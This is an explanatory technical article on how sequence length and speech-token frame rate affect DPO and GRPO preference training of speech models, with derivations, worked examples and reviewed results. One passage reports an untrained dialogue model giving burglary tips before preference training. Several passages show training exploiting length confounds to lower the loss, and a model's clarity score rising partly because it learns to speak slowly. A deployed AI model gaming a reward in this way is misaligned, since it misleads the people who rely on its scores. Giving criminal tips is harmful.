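# Sequence length and token frame rate in preference optimisation over speech tokens

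## What are speech tokens, and how do preference losses score them?

A speech language model generates speech much as a chatbot generates text. It predicts discrete symbols, called speech tokens, one after another from a fixed vocabulary, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into sound. After a first round of training on recordings, developers often add a second round, preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons or scores. For example, one rendering of a sentence may be clearer than another, or one spoken reply more helpful. Two common methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), come from work on text.

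Speech takes far more tokens than text. Ten seconds of spoken English is about 33 tokens as text, but a preference loss may have to score 125 to 4,000 speech tokens for the same ten seconds, depending on the tokeniser. Because these losses contain a term for every token, an utterance's duration and the tokeniser's design can both affect training, regardless of speech quality.

### From waveform to tokens

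*Moshi* (2024), a technical report from the laboratory Kyutai on a spoken dialogue model, describes the codec Mimi, an example of a tokeniser. Mimi passes a waveform of 24,000 samples per second through convolutional layers with strides of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2. Each layer shortens the signal by a factor equal to its stride, so Mimi produces one vector, called a frame, for every 1,920 samples. Each frame covers 80 milliseconds, so the frame rate is 12.5 Hz.

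Each frame is still a list of 512 continuous numbers. To make it discrete, the codec finds the closest match in a codebook, a learned list of 2,048 reference vectors, and keeps only the index of that match. One index describes 80 milliseconds of sound very coarsely, so Mimi uses eight codebooks and emits eight tokens per frame. In ordinary residual quantisation, each codebook encodes the error left by the previous one. In Mimi, only seven of the codebooks form such a chain. The eighth works alongside them and is also trained to match the features of WavLM, a speech model that learned from unlabelled audio.

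Researchers call the tokens from that separate codebook semantic because they track linguistic content, and those from the other seven acoustic because they carry the fine detail of the sound. These labels slightly oversimplify the division. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) reports that the acoustic codebooks correlate strongly with duration, though not with pitch, so timing information is probably not confined to the semantic tokens.

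Some tokenisers use a single codebook. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places a quantiser inside the encoder of a speech recognition network and produces 25 tokens per second, each with 6,561 possible values. A separate model restores the speaker's timbre afterwards. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) keeps the 25 Hz rate, and the review *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) mentions tokenisers of the same family at 12.5 Hz. The codec in *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) also runs at 12.5 Hz, but each frame has 37 tokens: one semantic token with 8,192 possible values and 36 acoustic tokens with 21 possible values each.

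### How generation ends

The language model generates tokens one at a time, conditioning each on the prompt and the tokens before it. In CosyVoice 2, the prompt contains the text to read and, for voice cloning, a sample of the target voice. Generation stops when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, or, in Voxtral TTS, an equivalent end-of-audio token.

As Du and colleagues point out, this means that the language model also determines the duration of the utterance. Each token covers a fixed length of time, 40 milliseconds at 25 Hz, so a longer vowel or pause takes more tokens. Any training that shifts the probabilities of those tokens, or of the end token, can change how long a spoken sentence lasts, even if that wasn't the aim.

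When a frame has several tokens, the model has to predict them in some order. Moshi runs a large network once per frame, then uses a small one to predict the frame's tokens one at a time. This saves much computation because the large network takes 12.5 steps per second of audio instead of 100. The number of predictions stays the same, however, so a loss over the full sequence still has a term for each one.

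### Fixed text and open dialogue

In text-to-speech synthesis, the words are fixed before the model starts, so a longer token sequence for the same text means the model is speaking more slowly, pausing more, or repeating and inventing material. *AlignDPO* (2026), a study of hallucination in text-to-speech models, measures one such fault, stalling, with a stretch ratio. This is the fraction of phones (individual speech sounds) that last at least twice as long as the average phone in the voice prompt. A high ratio indicates extra length without extra words. Fixed text also makes it easy to measure duration drift, a change during training in how long the model takes to say the same thing, by synthesising the same sentences before and after training and comparing their durations.

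A dialogue model composes its own reply, so a longer sequence may contain more words. A reply might double in length at a steady pace, and only a word count could distinguish this from slower speech. The content can also change while the duration stays almost the same. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained Moshi on preference pairs and show how it replied, before and after training, to a user who wants to break into a house. The original model offers tips in 26 words over 9.1 seconds, and the preference-trained model refuses in 28 words over 9.0 seconds. Neither duration nor speaking rate would reveal this change.

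Moshi is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. It emits audio tokens throughout the conversation, and while the user talks, those tokens decode to near-silence. *Moshi* describes no explicit boundary between turns. The token count of a conversation therefore depends on how long it lasts, and measuring the length of a reply requires choosing where it begins and ends. The model also predicts a text transcript of its own speech, padded to one text token per frame. In conversational English, about 65% of those text tokens are padding.

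### Counting tokens

For a recording of a given duration, the number of tokens in the loss is

$$N = f \times k \times d,$$

where $f$ is the frame rate in hertz, $k$ the number of tokens per frame that enter the loss, and $d$ the duration in seconds. The product $f \times k$ is the token rate. Du and colleagues use "token rate" for their 25 Hz, which is also the frame rate, but the two coincide only because their tokeniser has one codebook.

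The table applies the formula to ten seconds of speech. The text figure uses an average of 3.32 tokens per second, measured on a corpus of read English in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The last row describes the experiments in *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which applied DPO to a text-to-speech model built on the SoundStream codec.

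| What the count covers | Frame rate | Tokens per frame | Tokens in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text transcript | none | none | about 33 |
| Voxtral TTS, semantic tokens | 12.5 Hz | 1 | 125 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 25 Hz | 1 | 250 |
| Moshi, the model's own audio | 12.5 Hz | 8 | 1,000 |
| SoundStream, as in Tian and colleagues | 50 Hz | 8 | 4,000 |

A low frame rate does not guarantee a short sequence, because each frame can hold many tokens. The Voxtral row leaves out the 36 acoustic tokens per frame because a separate flow-matching loss trains them. With those included, ten seconds would come to 4,625 tokens, the highest count of all. Mimi can also run with more codebooks than Moshi uses. At 32 per frame, a setting that *Voxtral TTS* includes in its codec comparison, it would match the 4,000 tokens of the SoundStream set-up at a quarter of the frame rate.

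A half-second pause adds about 6 semantic tokens in Voxtral TTS, 50 audio tokens in Moshi and 200 in the SoundStream set-up. Each token adds one term to the sequence's log-probability, but the terms can differ in size. A Mimi token has 2,048 possible values (11 bits), while a Voxtral acoustic token has 21 (about 4.4 bits). Eight times as many tokens therefore need not carry eight times as much information, or change the log-probability eight times as much during training.

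### The sequence log-likelihood and the KL penalty

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the sequence of speech tokens and $\pi$ for the model. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is all earlier tokens. For a codec with several codebooks, $i$ runs over every token of every frame. Each log-probability term is zero or negative because a probability never exceeds one.

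Preference optimisation compares two models. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The log-ratio of an output is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means training has made the output more likely.

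Tian and colleagues and *FlexSpeech* (2025), another text-to-speech paper, both start from the same general objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first part is the expected reward $r$ over outputs that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. A larger coefficient $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. The divergence itself is an average log-ratio:

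$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}\right].$$

One can estimate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model by sampling outputs from the policy, adding up the token log-ratios in each, and averaging over the samples. It is zero if the two models agree completely and positive otherwise.

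### DPO

DPO uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Du and colleagues chose their pairs by word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, and by similarity to the target voice. Tian and colleagues generated ten spoken versions of each text, ranked them by a quality metric, and took winners from the top fifth and losers from the bottom fifth.

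The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), presents the method as a way to learn from such pairs without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

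The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term is the same for winner and loser, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The standard Bradley–Terry model of choice then takes the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ to be a sigmoid of the difference in rewards. Training the policy to make the observed preferences likely yields the DPO loss:

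$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Lambda_w - \Lambda_l)\big).$$

Here $\Lambda_w$ is the winner's log-ratio and $\Lambda_l$ is the loser's. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its argument, the scaled difference between the two log-ratios, is called the margin. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the winner's log-ratio then rises to +6 and the loser's falls to −4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tian and colleagues began with, the margin is 1 and the loss drops to about 0.31.

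DPO has no separate KL term and instead regularises the policy implicitly, through the reference model in its log-ratios. Each log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence, and the winner and the loser may have different numbers of tokens.

### GRPO

GRPO needs no ready-made pairs. For each prompt $q$ the current model generates a group of $G$ outputs $o_1, \ldots, o_G$, and a reward function scores each one. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applies the method to a language model for the game of Go, writes the advantage of output $i$ as

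$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

If four renderings of a sentence score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this comparison within the group replaces the second network that older methods train to estimate how good an output should be.

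In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, token $t$ of output $i$ contributes the term

$$s_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big] - \beta\, D_{i,t}.$$

Training maximises the average of these terms, taken first over the $N_i$ tokens of each output, then over the group and over prompts. For one prompt the objective $J$ is

$$J = \frac{J_1 + \cdots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{t=1}^{N_i} s_{i,t}.$$

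$\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the output. The loss pushes the token's current probability up when the advantage $A_i$ is positive and down when it is negative, and every token in the output has the same $A_i$. Clipping removes the incentive to raise the ratio above $1 + \varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below $1 - \varepsilon$ when the advantage is negative, which keeps single updates small. The KL term $D_{i,t}$ is estimated at each token and appears directly in the loss, whereas some earlier methods subtract it from the reward.

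The factor $1/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of tokens in the output, means that GRPO in this form averages over tokens, whereas DPO sums over them. $\beta$ therefore multiplies a per-token average in GRPO and a whole-sequence total in DPO, so a value of $\beta$ from one method has no direct equivalent in the other.

### Duration and tokenisation as confounds

A confound here is a change in a score or loss caused by duration or tokenisation rather than quality. For example, if the clearer rendering in most pairs is also the slower one, a model trained on those pairs may learn to speak slowly, and its clarity score may rise partly for that reason. Similarly, if two laboratories train on the same recordings with the same $\beta$, but one uses 125 tokens per ten seconds and the other uses 1,000, their margins can differ even if listeners hear no difference between the two models.

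*LatinX* (2025), a multilingual text-to-speech project, balanced its preference pairs by language, audio duration and the speaker's average pitch. This stops one range of durations from dominating the data set, but it does not by itself make the winner and loser of each pair equally long, and the DPO margin depends partly on the difference in their lengths.

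## How does the length of an utterance enter the loss?

The log-probability of an utterance falls as it gets longer, because every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports an average of about −2.5 per token when the text-to-speech model CosyVoice scores its own output. At that average, a 250-token rendering of a sentence has a log-probability of about −625, and a slower, 300-token rendering has about −750, which is 125 lower regardless of how good it sounds.

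Some preference losses work directly on these raw totals, with no reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes one of them, SLiC-HF, whose ranking part is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

This is zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by the constant $\delta$. If the winner is the 250-token rendering, it starts 125 ahead, so the ranking part contributes no gradient unless $\delta$ is larger than 125. If the winner is the 300-token rendering, the ranking part contributes a gradient at least until training has closed a gap of 125 that came entirely from length. Length therefore affects such losses from the first step.

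### DPO at the first step

In DPO, the policy and the reference model start out identical, so every token initially has a log-ratio of zero. The summed log-ratio is therefore zero for both the 250-token and the 300-token renderings.

In DPO, the part of the log-probability that the policy and the reference model share cancels, so only the changes made by training remain. Accounts of DPO sometimes miss this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that longer sequences have lower log-probabilities, so the loss can favour shorter responses when the winner is much longer than the loser. That warning fits SLiC-HF better than DPO.

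Length does affect the size of the first update, though. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write out the gradient for one pair, which in terms of the margin $m$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

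The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when $m = 0$, and shrinks as the margin grows. Each gradient in the bracket is a sum over tokens, so a longer sequence adds more terms. If those terms point in similar directions, the sum grows almost in proportion to the token count. *C2PO* (2025), a paper on bias in language models, makes this point about the size of DPO's updates. In practice, the optimiser reduces this effect. Vu and colleagues, for example, clip large gradients and use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

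### The margin after the policy has moved

Suppose the winner has $N_w$ tokens with a mean log-ratio of $a$, and the loser has $N_l$ tokens with a mean log-ratio of $b$. The margin is then

$$m = \beta\,(N_w a - N_l b).$$

Let $M$ be the mean of the two lengths and $D = N_w - N_l$ the length gap. Substituting $N_w = M + D/2$ and $N_l = M - D/2$ gives

$$m = \beta\left[M(a-b) + \frac{D(a+b)}{2}\right].$$

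The first term is the difference between the winner's and loser's mean log-ratios, multiplied by their average number of tokens, so it depends on length even if the two utterances are equally long. The second term is the difference in their lengths multiplied by the average of the two mean log-ratios. It is zero if the lengths are equal, and otherwise depends on whether training has made the pair as a whole more or less likely.

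The second term also allows DPO to lower the loss without distinguishing the winner from the loser. If every token's log-ratio shifts by the same amount $c$, the first term does not change, but the margin changes by $\beta D c$. Making both utterances less likely therefore raises the margin when the winner is shorter ($D < 0$), and making both more likely raises it when the winner is longer.

### The same difference over more tokens

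Take two renderings that each last ten seconds, so that $D = 0$. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose training has opened a gap of 0.01 per token between winner and loser. The token counts from the earlier table then give these margins:

| Tokens in the loss | Tokens in 10 seconds | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral TTS, semantic only | 125 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
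| Moshi, the model's own audio | 1,000 | 1 | 0.27 |
| SoundStream, as in Tian and colleagues | 4,000 | 4 | 0.02 |

At 125 tokens the pair still has nearly its full starting weight, but at 4,000 the sigmoid has saturated and the pair contributes almost nothing more to training. *C2PO* criticises DPO in general for this vanishing weight, arguing that optimisation stops once the model has a modest preference for the right answer. At a high token rate, training reaches that point after a smaller change in each token's log-probability.

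Measured over whole utterances, the saturation point is the same for both tokenisers. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 4 always means that the two log-ratios differ by 40, which is 0.32 per token over 125 tokens and 0.01 per token over 4,000. For pairs of equal length, $\beta$ and the token count affect the margin only through their product, so 32 times as many tokens has the same effect as a $\beta$ 32 times as large. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, gives the margin's growth with token count as the reason for replacing the sum with a mean.

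Within one dataset, a pair of 20-second utterances also reaches a margin of 4 at half the per-token gap that a pair of 10-second utterances needs. The longer pair's gradient therefore becomes small earlier in training, and shorter utterances have most of the influence on later updates.

### A length gap with no difference in quality

If the winner lasts 10 seconds, the loser lasts 12, and both have a mean log-ratio of −0.02, then training has made them equally less likely per token, without favouring either. With one codebook at 25 Hz, they have 250 and 300 tokens, and their log-ratios are −5 and −6. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 6) = +0.1. At 400 tokens per second, the log-ratios are −80 and −96, and the margin is +1.6.

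By DPO's measure, the second model's probability of preferring the winner is 83%. This preference arises entirely because the loser has more tokens, so the same small decline per token adds up to a larger total.

Swapping the labels so that the 12-second rendering wins reverses the sign of the margin, which becomes −1.6 at 400 tokens per second. The gradient weight rises to 0.83, compared with 0.17 when the shorter rendering wins. Pairs with slow winners are therefore weighted about five times as heavily in the update as equally informative pairs with fast winners. At 25 tokens per second, the ratio is only about 1.1.

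These effects reverse if the likelihoods rise. With a mean log-ratio of +0.02 for both utterances, the shorter winner has a margin of −1.6 and the longer winner has a margin of +1.6. The direction of the length effect therefore depends on whether training makes the paired utterances more or less likely.

### Why both likelihoods often fall

DPO can lower the likelihood of both the winner and the loser, because its loss only rewards a wider gap between them, and the gap still widens if the loser falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the winner's likelihood during successful training "likelihood displacement".

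Their simplest experiments rule out length as a necessary cause. They used DPO to train three language models, on one prompt at a time, to prefer one single-token answer over another. For each model and pair of answers, they measured the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training and averaged it over ten prompts. The average was at least 0.21 in every case they list. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to 0.03, while variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely.

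Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the two responses. A language model computes an internal vector, or hidden embedding, before predicting each token. Their similarity score sums these vectors over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the winner's sum. The higher the score, the more the winner's probability tends to fall. Two renderings of one sentence in the same voice seem likely to score high, though this is a guess from the theory rather than a measurement on speech.

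This score also depends on token counts. If every hidden embedding were the same vector $h$, the score would be $N_w(N_l - N_w)\lVert h\rVert^2$, which is positive exactly when the loser is longer. Real embeddings differ, but to the extent that they share a component, displacement should be worse for pairs in which the winner is shorter. The margin for these pairs also grows when all tokens become less likely.

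There is another reason to expect falling likelihoods, which concerns where the utterances come from. Developers often generate both members of a pair with the model they are about to train, as Tian and colleagues did. Averaged over outputs sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio can never be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

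Any change to the policy lowers, on average, the log-probability of outputs sampled from the old model. Outputs sampled from the trained policy have a higher log-probability under that policy than under the old model, on average, because their average log-ratio is the divergence in the KL penalty. These averages are over fresh samples, so a model can still raise the likelihood of the particular pairs in its training set, for example by memorising them.

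### What the examples take for granted

The decomposition is exact because $a$ and $b$ are averages. The worked examples rely on the added assumption that $a$ and $b$ stay the same when the utterance gets longer or the tokeniser emits more tokens per second.

Real speech can easily violate this. Suppose the extra two seconds in the 12-second loser are silence, which the policy and the reference model both predict with near certainty, so the log-ratios of those tokens are close to zero. At 25 tokens per second, winner and loser then both have a total log-ratio of −5, and the margin is 0 instead of +0.1. In the decomposition, the loser's mean log-ratio is about −0.0167, so the first term contributes about −0.09 and the second about +0.09. "Quality" and "length" are therefore poor labels for the two terms, because a change in pacing can show up in either one.

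The comparison between tokenisers is even less certain, because sixteen times as many tokens need not change the log-probability sixteen times as much. If the total log-ratio of the utterance stayed the same, the margin would not depend on the token rate at all. The factor of 32 in the first example assumes that per-token shifts are the same for both tokenisers, and how far that holds is an empirical question.

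### The length-sensitivity argument in text models

The concern about length in DPO comes from work on text, where developers noticed that trained models gave longer and longer answers. Many blamed the data, because annotators often prefer longer responses. Lu and colleagues argued in June 2024 that the summed loss is also responsible. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) then named the effect length sensitivity and gave a theoretical explanation for it in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*.

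Liu and colleagues differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and take the ratio of the results:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}.$$

A longer response usually has a much lower probability, so the loss is much more sensitive to it. One paper concludes that DPO mainly changes the probability of the longer response, raising it if that response is preferred and lowering it if it is rejected. Lowering the probability of a long rejected response does not by itself make the short preferred one more likely, so on balance the model drifts towards long answers.

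The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Training adjusts parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability is that probability times its effect on the log-probability, so the small probability in the denominator cancels. This leaves the gradient given by Lu and colleagues, in which winner and loser have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. For the 250-token and 300-token renderings, the ratio above would be about $10^{54}$. If it described actual updates, the shorter rendering would receive almost no training. Length instead affects the update through the number of terms in each gradient and through the margin.

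The experiments do not depend on this derivation. Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 text preference pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. They compared DPO with their own method, LD-DPO. In the longer response of each pair, LD-DPO multiplies the log-probability of every token past the shorter response's length by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the excess tokens. The table shows the average answer length in tokens on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

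| Model | Before | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models by 8% to 41%, and LD-DPO undid the increase. After correcting for length, LD-DPO's win rate was also about two to five percentage points higher than DPO's. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, DPO lengthened the answers of five models and shortened those of the sixth, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from 359 tokens to 321.

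In an ablation on Llama3-8B-Instruct, discounting the excess tokens only in winners cut the average answer from 393 tokens to 352, and discounting them only in losers cut it to 351. Long losers therefore seem to contribute as much to verbosity as long winners, which Liu and colleagues had named as the main cause. That fits the decomposition if likelihoods are falling. A long loser then inflates the margin and lowers the pair's gradient weight, so the short winner has less influence than it should.

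The discount has to apply to both the policy and the reference model. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which later used LD-DPO for reasoning models, prints the loss with a discounted likelihood for the policy and an ordinary one for the reference model. Taken literally, this would stop the two likelihoods from cancelling at the start of training. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50 excess tokens with a log-probability of −2.5 each, the longer response would start with a log-ratio of +62.5 instead of 0.

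Lu and colleagues tested the length gap more directly. They extracted two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the winner was always longer and one where it was always shorter, and trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training. It rose to 51.0 with longer winners and fell to 40.6 with shorter ones. The model trained on shorter winners dropped from 37 to 6 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following.

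Lu and colleagues attribute this collapse to underestimated rewards. They argue that a longer winner gets an inflated reward and so contributes more to the gradient, while a shorter winner contributes less. In their gradient formula, however, an inflated reward lowers the pair's weight. The decomposition suggests a different explanation. If every winner is shorter, a general fall in likelihood raises every margin, and no pair in the dataset discourages this. Testing this explanation would require the mean log-ratios of winners and losers separately. Either way, unequal length was a large part of the problem. When Lu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of tokens from winner and loser, the model trained on the same short-winner pairs scored 49.7.

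A summed loss does not seem to guarantee longer outputs. Lu and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO, and its answers on AlpacaEval 2 stayed at 421 to 422 tokens. With the same model, dataset and benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that answers grew by 67 tokens. Differences in training or decoding settings must explain the discrepancy.

The link between reward and length also depends on whose outputs one scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 measurements by Park and colleagues, which predate Lu and colleagues' analysis. In those measurements, DPO's implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, correlated weakly with length on the training distribution but substantially on the trained model's own samples. The sampling argument above predicts such a contrast, because log-ratios are positive on average for the policy's own outputs, and longer outputs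 have more terms to add. When *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the implicit reward to choose new preference pairs, their length differences were heavily skewed, whereas those in UltraFeedback were almost symmetric. A second round of DPO on the skewed pairs can reinforce long answers further.

### Measurements on speech tokens

Vu and colleagues provide evidence from speech on the falling likelihoods and sensitivity to $\beta$ in this account. They trained two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, with DPO on summed log-probabilities. The winners were "expert" utterances, either real recordings or the output of a stronger synthesiser, and the losers were the model's own speech. After training, they measured the mean log-ratio per token on fixed sets of both kinds of utterance.

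With $\beta = 0.1$ and real recordings as winners, CosyVoice's mean log-ratio was −0.348 for the experts and −1.448 for its own earlier speech. No expert utterance in the test set became more likely. Both means were also negative for GPT-SoVITS, and for both models when the experts were synthetic. The exception was a staged procedure in which the first winners combined the opening of an expert utterance with the model's own continuation. After this procedure, with recordings as experts, GPT-SoVITS had means of +0.102 for the experts and −0.370 for its own speech.

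These figures give a rough estimate of the two terms of the margin. For CosyVoice, $a - b$ is 1.1 and $(a+b)/2$ is about −0.9. If winner and loser average 250 tokens, the first term contributes 27.5 to the margin. A 50-token length gap raises or lowers the margin by about 4.5, which is a sixth as much and far too little to reverse its sign. Length gaps should matter more early in training, or when winner and loser are harder to tell apart than a recording and a synthetic voice.

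A margin of 27.5 is also far beyond the point where the sigmoid saturates, so the policy evidently kept changing after saturation. Adam may be one reason, since it can turn uniformly small gradients into sizeable steps.

When the expert utterances became less likely, the word error rate rose in one case and fell in another. CosyVoice's rate on the LibriTTS test set rose from 3.87% to 4.59% with recordings as experts, but fell to 3.27% with synthetic experts, even though their likelihood had dropped by almost the same amount (−0.318). Vu and colleagues also tested APO-zero and NCA, two losses that score winner and loser separately. Both slightly raised the likelihood of the expert recordings and lowered that of the model's own speech, and the error rate stayed close to its starting value.

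The length-gap term has no such test on speech. Vu and colleagues measured word errors, speaker similarity and predicted quality, but they did not measure speaking rate, compare pairs with longer and shorter winners, or vary the token rate. Their comparison of two values of $\beta$ is the nearest substitute for varying the token rate, because for pairs of equal length a tenfold cut in $\beta$ has the same effect on the margin as a tenfold cut in tokens. When they lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the per-token gap between expert and model speech grew from 1.1 to 18.8, and the word error rate rose from 4.59% to 29.78%. If per-token shifts carry over between tokenisers, moving from a codec with 400 tokens per second to one with 25 at the same $\beta$ has the same effect on the margin as a sixteenfold cut in $\beta$.

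## Why does speech become slower, faster or cut short after preference training?

Speaking rate can change after training because length enters the DPO margin, but there are other possible causes. Slow speech may earn a higher reward, for instance because a speech recogniser makes fewer errors on it. The preferred and rejected renderings may also differ systematically in length, since a rendering that loops is long and one that stops early is short. These causes need different remedies. For example, dividing the loss by length does not correct a reward that is higher for slow speech.

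### Telling the causes apart

Mean duration alone gives little information about how speech has changed. Suppose a model takes 8 seconds to read a 30-syllable sentence, including one second of pauses, and after training it averages 9.2 seconds over many samples. The table shows three changes that would produce that average.

| | Mean duration | Median duration | Syllables per second, without pauses | Pause share |
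|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 s | 8.0 s | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Longer pauses | 9.2 s | 9.2 s | 4.3 | 24% |
| Slower syllables | 9.2 s | 9.2 s | 3.7 | 12.5% |
| One output in 20 runs on to 32 s | 9.2 s | 8.0 s | 4.3 | 12.5% |

The last row's syllable rate and pause share cover only the 19 outputs that end normally. Longer pauses and slower syllables can be distinguished by articulation rate and pause share, but not by speaking rate, which includes pauses and falls from 3.75 to 3.26 syllables per second in both middle rows. Runaway outputs can be identified by a missing end token, because the model reaches its maximum permitted length without producing one.

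In truncated speech, the model produces the end token too early and the last words are missing. Its speaking rate has to be calculated from the syllables in the audio, not the script. If a model stops halfway through a 30-syllable sentence after 4 seconds, dividing all 30 syllables by 4 gives 7.5 syllables per second, even though the model didn't speak faster.

These measurements describe the change, but finding its cause also requires varying one part of the training at a time. If the reward is responsible, slower versions of the same text should already score higher before training, and the change should appear with any method that optimises that reward. If the preference pairs are responsible, the change should weaken or vanish when winners and losers have matching lengths. It should also depend on how the losers fail, with looping losers mainly reducing runaway outputs and truncated losers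 mainly making early end tokens rarer.

If the summed loss causes the drift, the drift should change with $\beta$, the token rate or length normalisation, even when the pairs and labels stay the same. The margin decomposition shows that the effect of a length gap depends on whether the likelihoods of winner and loser are rising or falling, but it can't be used to predict what the model will generate instead. Probability taken away from the tokens of a training utterance may go to the end token, which shortens speech, or to pauses and longer vowels, which lengthen it. Measuring the end token's log-ratio mid-sentence and at the proper end would help to show which is happening.

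### Recognition rewards and slow speech

Li, Rech and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, tested the effect of slower speech without any further training. Their system builds on F5-TTS, which does not predict speech tokens one by one. It fixes the length of an utterance in advance and then fills in a spectrogram of that length. The usual length estimate follows the pace of the voice prompt:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{L_{\text{prompt}}}{T_{\text{prompt}}} \cdot T_{\text{target}}.$$

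$L_{\text{prompt}}$ is the duration of the prompt, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ and $T_{\text{target}}$ are the numbers of text tokens in the prompt and the new sentence, and $s$ is a speed factor. Setting $s$ to 0.9 makes every utterance about 11% longer.

The benefit of speaking slowly varies with the material. On 1,088 English test items, it lowered the same model's word error rate by a fifth, from 4.01% to 3.21%. On a second test set of 903 short sentences with emphasised words, the rate fell only from 3.31% to 3.22%.

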